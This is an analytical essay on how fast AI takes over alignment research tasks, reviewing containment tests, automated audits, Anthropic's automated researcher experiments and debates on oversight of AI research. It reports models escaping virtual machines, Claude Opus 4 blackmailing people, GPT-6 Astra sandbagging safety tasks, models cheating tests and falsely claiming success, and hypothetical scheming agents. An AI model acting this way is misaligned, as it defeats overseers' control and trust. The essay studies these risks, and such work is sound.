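The shortest lag is for testing containment, the barriers that keep a model in training away from outside systems. On 18 August 2026, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which included plans to secure its research environments. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. By 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack its own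 containment. The models found several weaknesses, including ways out of virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

Only 66 days separate the two posts. This is probably the best example for the counterargument, because the skill that made the task urgent also made the models good at it. But engineers were checking whether programs could escape closed environments long before language models existed, so someone who counts from then would say that people did this task for decades.

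Auditing has a clearer starting point in May 2025, the date of Anthropic's first alignment assessment, a pilot that found Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people. By November the company was using automated audits to compare its models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike explains that staff give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The agent tries to get the model to misbehave, and a separate model judges the conversation. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far. People still supply scenarios and decide what to do about the results, so AI has taken over only part of the task.

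For the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the table counts from the years when researchers published the benchmarks that AI agents later worked on. The choice of starting year makes a large difference for social bias, where the agents worked on tests from 2023 and on another that drew on a 2004 study of hiring discrimination. The lag is about three years if counted from 2023 and 22 if counted from 2004.

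The end dates are uncertain too. AI may have been able to do a task long before anyone asked it to, so the true lag may be shorter than the one in the table.

### What Claude took over during 2025

The dates for transcript reading come from Leike's January 2026 essay, which lists research work that Claude had taken on at Anthropic. At the start of 2025, people wrote most of the research code by hand, and a year later Claude was writing almost all of it. Claude could also carry out standard procedures, such as testing a model or training it on example answers, mostly by itself. It did the automated audits and most of the transcript reading.

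These changes were fast, but they don't measure an automation lag, because most of the tasks were much older than a year. People have written research code, for example, for as long as the field has existed. The list shows that AI can take over an old task quickly once it is good enough, but not how soon it becomes good enough at a new one.

The poll of alignment managers from around the same time suggests a smaller effect than the list does. The managers would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, or two to five people on a team of 20. If 18 people with the tools get as much done as 20 without them, each person's output has risen by 11%; if 15 do, it has risen by a third.

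Tools that wrote almost all the code raised each person's productivity by perhaps 11% to 33%, similar to the gain for the radiologists in Todd's example. The poll was informal, though, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

### Nine agents and one problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes the company's first experiment with agents that run their own alignment research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. Burns and colleagues had studied the problem in 2023.

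The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers, with 1 meaning the whole gap. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 65% using only the teacher's answers recovers a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the strong model had four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the weak one half a billion, both tiny by the standards of 2026. The models had to judge which of two chat answers was better. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools. The agents chose their own experiments, shared results and code, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score.

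Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which scored 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its second experiment, their time would cost $16,800. The agents cost roughly the same, including computing, and got a much better result. They were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones.

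The methods transferred unevenly. The best scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance, and the researchers suspect they applied the method poorly. Anthropic describes it in a summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may still do better at that scale.

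Whether AI automated this task in April therefore depends on what its users need. Agents could do the work for someone who wanted a good score on a small model, but there was no evidence yet that they could replace a developer's researchers in training a production model. The problem also suits automation unusually well because it has a single objective score that agents can try to raise, which is why Anthropic picked it.

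### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had a definition and a benchmark. The agents had to find training methods that reduced each one.

For each failure, four AI "librarians" first surveyed the existing research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent described a training method in a short paper and wrote the code. Another model checked the code against the rules, which banned copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions. A small model was then trained with the method for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a powerful AI chip. A separate program scored the result and posted the score for all five agents to see.

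A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmark scores, which Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closes 64% of the gap on one and 16% on the other scores 32%, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero. This stops an agent from winning by doing very well on a single benchmark.

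For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap the agents closed | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | 0.0 |
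| Deception | States something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is reading | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | No human ideas |
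| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

According to Chen and colleagues, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to outscore the best human idea. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, so the times for those two failures are how long the agents took to score above zero. The only human idea for power seeking damaged the model's general abilities too much to qualify. On the four failures where people had a valid idea that scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

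The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, whereas the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate true performance. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed only 10% of the gap, but it beat everything five agents produced in their first 14 hours. The agents seem to have won there through many rounds of trial and error, since their first guesses were no better than the humans' ideas.

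An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of the chips.

### How far the August results carry over

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The agents could easily have found tricks that worked only on the benchmarks they could practise on, so this is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour more widely. In open-ended audits, where another AI invented new situations, the models also misbehaved less in almost every case. The improvements held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

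The training made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in half of them. The models still passed the check on general abilities because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Most of the models had two to seven billion parameters, but one trial was closer to a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training. But the audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the result doesn't measure the other things Anthropic's training is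 meant to achieve.

None of this shows that AI quickly takes over new safety tasks. The agents did the work in 6.4 hours in 2026, but the failures had already been familiar for years. Sycophancy had a benchmark in 2023, so the lag between that benchmark and automation was roughly three years.

The agents also relied heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, which trains a model on its own answers after removing the flattering ones. On power seeking, 95% used a standard technique for training a model to prefer some answers over others. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. This was a single run, so the size of the drop may be partly luck. A failure that nobody has studied has no literature or benchmark, and according to the paper,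 the agents would have nothing to improve without a benchmark.

Chen and colleagues suggest ways around this. One is a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Another would predict which failures the next model is likely to have, based on its training and the failures of earlier models. If either worked well, people would lose much of the head start they have under premise 3.

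### Who chose the direction

After the April experiment, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, called proposing research directions "the only meaningful role a human played". Without different directions to start from, the agents all settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the people.

By August it had become doubtful that agents needed people even to supply starting ideas. Chen and colleagues gave agents a human-written idea in 30 new runs and let them choose their own in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. All the agents had read the same survey of earlier work, which may have provided the variety that people supplied in April.

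But Clark leaves out that, before the agents started, people chose the problem, built the datasets and put a lot of effort into making the score hard to cheat. Wen and colleagues think that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over proposing and testing ideas. In the August experiment, people also decided which ten failures to study and inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark by hand before accepting it. Human work on well-specified problems therefore seems to be moving from having ideas to deciding what counts as a good result.

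### Tests made of unfamiliar problems

If AI could master unfamiliar problems quickly, a lack of examples would protect human work less. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this ability with small puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The games come with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. Less than six months later, on 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had scored 99.9%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, is also nearly solved. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best entry in its annual competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

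These scores depend a lot on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The set-up used for the 99.9% score also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the result to the software, since Astra's best score with the standard set-up was 62.7%. With the same amount of reasoning per move, changing the set-up raised Astra's score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost from about $41,000 to $19,000.

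For automation, it doesn't matter much whether an improvement comes from the model or the software, because an employer can use both, but it does matter for dating when AI became able to do a task. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar jump for GPT-5.6, an existing model. In one of the games, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with OpenAI's. The model had this ability before anybody found the settings that brought it out, and the same could easily be true of safety tasks that AI appears to do badly.

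Astra also used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. At least in these games, people no longer have the temporary lead on new tasks that Farboodi and colleagues describe in their sketch.

A new safety task can be harder than an unfamiliar game, however. Games are designed so that people can win them, and the software detects when they do. When a researcher first suspects that a model is hiding something, the model may not be hiding anything, or the researcher may have no way to find out.

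### Why benchmarks make the lag look short

Measuring the automation lag by the life of a benchmark is convenient because both ends have dates, but it leaves out the time people spend noticing a problem, working out what to measure and writing the questions. If the moving-target argument is right, people do most of the work during that time.

Suppose a new kind of misbehaviour first occurs in January. Staff notice it in June and publish a benchmark for it in December, and AI agents solve the benchmark the following February. That is two months after the benchmark was published, but 13 months after the misbehaviour first occurred.

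OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks showed new kinds of failure during internal use, which the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests. If AI now does well on those tests, readers won't be able to tell from the tests' publication date how long the failures went unnoticed or how much work it took to define them.

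A benchmark for safety research itself would fill part of the gap in the record. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposed one in November, but it doesn't exist yet. Narrower benchmarks do exist, such as AuditBench for auditing techniques, and AI companies already build or buy safety research tasks to test their models privately. A large public benchmark would show which kinds of safety research AI can do and which models do them best. If its owners ran it on every new model, it would also show when AI first managed each task.

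It would probably shorten the lag as well as measure it, since frmsaul hopes the companies would compete for the top score. People would still have to decide which scores are worth raising. Some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A model might also score below its ability on purpose, as OpenAI has caught GPT-6 Astra doing on safety research tasks.

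### Unfinished tasks and the trend

A task that AI hasn't taken over has no measured lag. Leaving out such tasks makes the average lag too short, because the tasks that take longest to automate are the most likely to be left out. It can also create a trend where none exists.

As an invented example, suppose four safety tasks appear at the start of every year. AI always takes over one of them after one year, another after two, another after three and the last after four. The true average is 2.5 years and never changes. At the end of 2026, someone who looks only at the finished tasks would find this:

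| Year the tasks appeared | Finished by the end of 2026 | Average lag of the finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 of 4 | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 3 of 4 | 2.0 years |
| 2025 | 2 of 4 | 1.5 years |
| 2026 | 1 of 4 | 1.0 year |

The lag seems to have fallen by more than half in three years, even though AI is no faster than before, because tasks from 2026 can only be among the finished ones if their lag was a year or less.

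Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they solve it by counting each patient for as long as they could follow them. In the example, all 16 tasks appeared at least a year ago, and AI took over four of them within a year, so 75% remained. Nine of the remaining tasks appeared at least two years ago, and AI took over three of those in their second year, which leaves two-thirds of 75%, or 50%. By the same method, 25% remain after three years and none after four. Adding up the shares still open at the start of each year (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) gives the correct average lag of 2.5 years.

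The real record has the same bias. Chen and colleagues name two problems as hard to supervise, and AI has taken over neither. One is eliciting latent knowledge, which dates from 2021. The other is scalable oversight, or supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge, for which they cite a 2022 paper. AI became useful at weak-to-strong training after roughly two and a half years, at auditing after about six months and at containment testing after about two months, an average of just over a year. Counting the two unfinished problems as five and four years so far raises the average to at least 2.4 years.

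Five hand-picked cases are far too few for a reliable average, and people haven't solved the two unfinished problems either. But the choice of cases probably makes the bias worse, because Anthropic picked its 2026 problems for their clear scores. The tasks with known lags are therefore mostly ones that suited AI from the start.

Progress on tasks with clear scores seems to have been fast. In April, Anthropic's agents worked on a single problem, and the method researchers tried on a production model made no measurable difference. Four months later, agents had reduced ten failures, and an AI had come within seven percentage points of Anthropic's own alignment training on those failures. The experiments differ too much to give a rate of improvement, but both results would have been hard to imagine at the start of 2025, when people still wrote most of the research code.

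The record doesn't show whether the lag is rising or falling for new tasks that lack a score. The fairest test would compare tasks of the same age, for instance by measuring the share of each year's new tasks that AI took over within 12 months. In the invented example, that share is 25% every year, which correctly shows no change. The failures OpenAI found in its long-running model could be an early real case, since they will be a year old in July 2027.

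## Whether people can check, or still do, the newest safety tasks

When AI first does a safety task, the people who need the result don't yet know whether they can trust it. The automation lag therefore includes both the time until AI can do the task and the further time until people have good reason to rely on its work.

In OpenAI's containment tests, for example, an engineer can confirm a model's reported way out of a virtual machine by following the same steps. The engineer has no similar check when the model reports that there is no way out, because the model may have missed a weakness or withheld one.

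General-purpose AI mainly shortens the time it takes AI to learn a new task. Suppose AI can do a task after six months, and the developer then spends 18 months comparing its answers with people's before using them unchecked. If AI learns the task twice as fast, the time before unchecked use falls only from 24 months to 21. People have work throughout that period, first doing the task and then checking AI's attempts.

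### Why reliance comes later than ability

Developers have good reason to check current models' work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. New safety tasks are likely to bring out the same behaviour, because they are often hard and nobody may know yet whether a given one has a solution.

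*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, concludes that people catch agents' errors only if they look at the right part of the work, trust the agent to the right degree and meet a recorded standard for telling good results from bad. Otherwise an unchecked result can pass for one that a person has verified. The survey also cites a large study in which people choosing from a shortlist made by AI did better than either people or AI alone.

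People at the leading companies may soon spend most of their time reviewing AI's work. Piper (2026) reports in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI soon do most of the work of developing better AI. People would eventually just read the results of its experiments and review its reports.

How long people should keep checking depends on how much damage an error would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking one result costs $500 and catches every error. If an error would do $10,000 of damage, checking stops being worthwhile once AI is wrong less than 5% of the time. If an error would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold is one in two million. To be 95% confident of meeting the 5% threshold, a developer needs about 60 results in a row without an error. For the one-in-two-million threshold, the developer needs about six million, far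 more than it is likely to get from a new safety task before the next model arrives.

Some mistakes in safety work may also be impossible to undo. Carlsmith points out that a developer can try again if an AI's cheating or flattery ruins a training run in capabilities research, but may not get another chance if the same behavior leaves a critical flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe.

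Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a more hopeful view, that progress has come in smaller steps than some people feared, so researchers can learn from each model instead of having to succeed the first time. Anthropic's quick progress against blackmail fits this view. But learning from mistakes works only while someone notices them and the damage is recoverable.

### When the checker has the same blind spots

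A developer with too many results to review can have AI models check each other's work. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 10% of the flaws in a set of safety reports. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the flaws get past both, but if they miss exactly the same flaws, 10% still get through.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They agreed substantially more often if both were accurate, or if they shared a developer or basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend.

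*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined AI judges that choose the better of two answers. Their shared errors made a consensus look more reliable than it was and sometimes changed the conclusion of an evaluation. More accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to be wrong on the same cases. This requires a set of cases with known answers, which a new safety task usually lacks.

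This is a problem for the counterargument, which relies on better models being better tools. A more capable model probably catches more flaws, but the ones it misses are more likely to be ones other capable models miss too.

It also gives people a reason to stay involved after AI outperforms them. If a model misses 10% of flaws, a person misses 40%, and their mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 4%. Adding a second model that misses the same flaws as the first would leave the figure at 10%. These studies didn't test models on safety research, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

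### How honest research could give a false all-clear

People and AI may start to miss the same flaws. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, gives several reasons why AI's remaining errors could be the ones people overlook.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer that uses each generation of agents, alongside human researchers, to study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing an aim of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the first agent isn't scheming and no agent sabotages the research.

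Checking work can become harder when tasks are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. Others are hard to supervise because people systematically misjudge them.

Alignment research depends on several of these harder tasks. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberate flaws. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the real system from the results. Even work with a clear goal requires such judgements. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret what happens.

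Early in automation, people make most of the important judgements, such as setting the targets and putting together the safety assessment. Later, agents propose their own measures of alignment and assemble more of the assessment, while people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. A flaw in an agent's measure would affect every study that relied on it.

People will miss some of the agents' errors. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could realize from the name that it is taking a test. Later agents may also rely on arguments that no human can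 follow.

Checking gets harder as the amount of research grows. Suppose agents write 100 reports a month, ten of which contain a serious error, and reviewers catch eight of the ten. If agents write 1,000 reports a month at the same error rate, and rushed reviewers catch only half of the errors, 50 serious errors get through each month instead of two.

Errors can also affect many pieces of evidence at once. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next agent is safe. Suppose any one of them, if sound, would be enough to show this, and each has a 20% chance of being unsound. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are unsound is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of AI behaviour, and their only possible flaw is a 20% chance that this theory is wrong, the probability is one in five.

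Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as those in two papers that use the same technique. Others come from agents' shared training or human reviewers' shared biases. Evidence can also become unreliable suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't may become unreliable at once. The developer could end up with a confident but wrong assessment despite careful papers and thorough human reviews, even though no agent tried to deceive anyone.

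Other sciences have recovered from errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm, but with a mistake in alignment, the developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues show how this could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook errors, so the argument for keeping people involved depends on AI research being worse in these respects. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect that, but they also acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

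### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard fuzzy tasks reliably the first time. Human approval alone can't teach them this, because people approve of some wrong answers. The paper considers two alternatives.

A developer could train agents on a similar task that people can score, and rely on the skill carrying over. For instance, to get agents to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, it could train them to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the training won't help much. The developer would need either a good theory of which skills carry over or some way to judge the harder task directly.

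Scalable oversight is meant to provide that judgement, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, two AIs argue about whether a piece of research is flawed, and a person may only need to judge the point that decides the argument. But some of the smaller questions remain fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that depend on the same uncertain assumptions.

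Companies don't seem to use these methods much yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known research on extending human oversight to the huge volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest improving the methods through experiments in which somebody knows the right answer. Non-experts could use AI to judge work that experts can judge directly. Agents could attempt research that people completed after the agents' training data ended. One team could have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another team uses AI to help find them.

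They also suggest a way to reduce the reading. One agent would turn a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. If the predictions were good, people could read just the new studies without losing much. In an online discussion of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, one participant wondered whether a better interface might also help people get useful work from many agents in parallel, even if they trusted each result less than a human researcher's.

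These projects would shorten the time before people can rely on AI's work. They are also new safety tasks, and AI could do much of the experimental work on them.

### Judging research that no experiment can settle

Carlsmith is more hopeful because some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. In the easiest cases, researchers only have to see whether a number, such as the share of tests on which a model cheats, goes up or down. Much of the remaining work resembles what he calls normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists here, because they can inspect and alter the models they study and run many of their experiments at the speed of a computer.

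Conceptual research is harder to judge because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and predictions about the future, where disagreements tend to persist. He defines the category by how people can test an idea, so he excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual breakthrough that experiments and mathematics could test. An argument about how a future AI might cause harm may have no such test until it's too late.

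He wants to automate the research that people can test with numbers and experiments, then use that automated research to find better ways of judging arguments. For example, researchers could have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see whether a person who doesn't know the answer picks the true one. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find readers who miss the mistakes, and test whether AI helps those readers spot them. AI agents could run many of these experiments and invent new ones.

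When people can't judge an AI's work directly, they can examine how the AI produced it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes an alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent such a detailed and consistent story, though a superintelligent suspect could easily do so. With less capable AI, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. The results would give some evidence of how well it does on problems too hard for them to mark, provided the model isn't deliberately misleading them.

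These methods may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could judge new research in string theory, even with the work divided into small questions and AIs debating them. Experiments also can't settle a doubt that nobody has raised. Researchers can often check an AI's claim that a test measures the wrong thing, but if the AI reports no problem, they don't know whether it missed one.

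Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI researcher as good as the best human experts without major new ideas that are hard to test. He expects superintelligence to require more conceptual research, but by then AI could help with it.

### Leike and Pfau on fuzzy tasks

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike accepts that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, the kind on which Anthropic made little progress in 2025. The company doesn't really know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve.

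Leike doesn't think this has to delay automation. He points to areas where researchers can already measure progress, and to ways of making up for poor research judgement. Agents could try lots of ideas, including many that a good researcher would dismiss, and somebody could then filter the findings. The agents could also repeat the most interesting experiments many times to see which results hold up.

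Anthropic's work on ten known failures, by Chen and colleagues, supports him where good benchmarks exist. But when Anthropic announced the work, it called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argued in a published reply to Leike that shared errors are a more serious obstacle than any lack of good judgement in models. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model or a few closely related models do most of the research, a whole field can make the same subtle mistake without anyone noticing.

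Pfau adds that nobody can check the fuzzy judgements separately, because they are part of all the work. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to report. He worries that these judgements will get worse as models surpass people, because models will have fewer human examples to learn from and training will depend more on which answers people prefer.

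His objection weakens Leike's suggestion about repeating experiments. Repetition exposes chance results, but if a model plots the wrong quantity because of a habit it learned in training, it may do so on all ten attempts. Having another company's model repeat the work should help, since models from different developers share fewer errors. This may help less as models improve, because more accurate models make more similar errors.

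Pfau co-wrote the paper, so his reply isn't independent support for it. He and Leike are also mostly predicting how AI would behave as a researcher. Better evidence would come from planting the same error in several agents' work and measuring how often other agents catch it.

### When people can't do the task either

If AI's work is unreliable, people can fall back on doing the task themselves only if premise 4 is true and they are able to do it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, Evan Hubinger agreed with Leike that people could still understand what models did.

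A more capable system might do things too complex for anyone to understand, or hide problems too subtle for anyone to notice. Hiring more people to read its transcripts wouldn't help much. Hubinger hopes interpretability will let researchers look inside such a system instead. A more capable model can behave better during a test, but it may be no better at keeping signs of the test out of its internal computations. If he is right, people could still check a system by looking inside it after reading its transcripts stops working.

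People may also be able to do a task, but too slowly to keep up with new models. If they need two years to understand a new kind of failure and a new model arrives every six months, they can't finish before the next model appears.

The table sorts tasks by whether people and AI can do them well enough and soon enough to be useful.

| Can people do it? | Can AI do it? | Example | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
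| Yes | No | Deciding whether a new test captures the worry behind it | The task itself |
| Yes | Yes | Reading one agent transcript | Check AI's work until they can rely on it |
| No | Yes | Reading millions of transcripts within a month | Check samples and decide how far to trust the rest |
| No | No | Guaranteeing honest answers from an AI that can fool its evaluators | Look for a method, or hold back the system |

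The moving-target argument assumes that only people can do a new task at first. If premise 4 fails, a task may instead start as one that nobody can do and later become one that only AI can do. New tasks could then appear faster than ever without people doing any of them.

People might still have work checking AI's results. People can sometimes follow a proof they could never have found, and the same may be true of some solutions to safety problems. But being able to do a task doesn't guarantee being able to check AI's version of it. Carlsmith points out that researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They may not have that evidence about an AI, so they would have to examine its work more closely.

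If neither people nor AI can do a necessary task, there may be plenty of research to fund, but it might not succeed in time. Carlsmith considers the possibility that even an AI that does research as well as the best human experts couldn't make superintelligence safe. The remaining options would be never to build it, or to enhance human researchers first, perhaps by emulating human brains on computers. Automated research could still produce evidence of the danger, which might persuade people to stop.

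### Whether each model can align the next

Some researchers hope that human safety work can eventually end. In 2022 Leike proposed building a "minimal viable product for alignment", a system that would help people develop better alignment techniques. This was a less ambitious goal than solving alignment once and for all. In 2023 he told Filan that OpenAI planned to train a roughly human-level alignment researcher and ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.

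Leike kept this aim after moving to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wants a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He thinks this is much easier than aligning superintelligence directly, because people can understand the work of a researcher at their own level. And if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an AI that is equally good at research should be able to as well.

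The AI researcher could then help align a slightly more capable model, which could help align the next one, and so on. If this worked, gains in capability could keep creating safety tasks forever, with AI doing all of them. People might still review the research as it came out and step in when they found a problem. Carlsmith thinks they could do this without delaying the work.

A single failure could break the chain. Suppose each model has a 98% chance of aligning its successor, independently of the others. The chance of ten successes in a row is then about 82%, and the chance of fifty is about 36%. Developers could improve these odds by noticing and repairing failures, but a misaligned model might sabotage the research that would expose it or pass its own aims on to its successor.

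The gaps in ability between successive models also have to stay small. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that each agent can do whatever extra research its successor requires. If progress speeds up but companies don't release models more often, each agent will have to help align a system further beyond its own abilities.

Hubinger calls the plan very good, but he gives four reasons why people should keep working on the hard parts of alignment themselves. Automation is gradual, so research may still need a lot of human involvement when the hard problems come up. Aligning the automated researcher may require people to solve some of them first. People who haven't worked on the problems won't know what to ask of the researcher or how to judge its progress. And if companies are racing each other, there may be too little time to leave everything to the end.

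Three of these reasons support human work during the transition but not necessarily after it. The concern about aligning the researcher is more fundamental, because the chain must start with a trustworthy model. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he doubts that these models have tested the difficult part of the problem. When models have misbehaved, they have often written their bad intentions in their visible reasoning, and researchers have been able to bring out the behaviour in staged scenarios. He expects later models to hide such intentions better.

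He worries most about training models to achieve long-term goals in the real world, such as running a profitable business. Such training could reward them for gathering resources and influence, and a model with its own long-term aims would have a reason to pretend to be aligned. In early 2024 he gave this problem a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic. In November 2025 he still considered it the most concerning threat, but thought companies had done too little of this kind of training to learn much about it.

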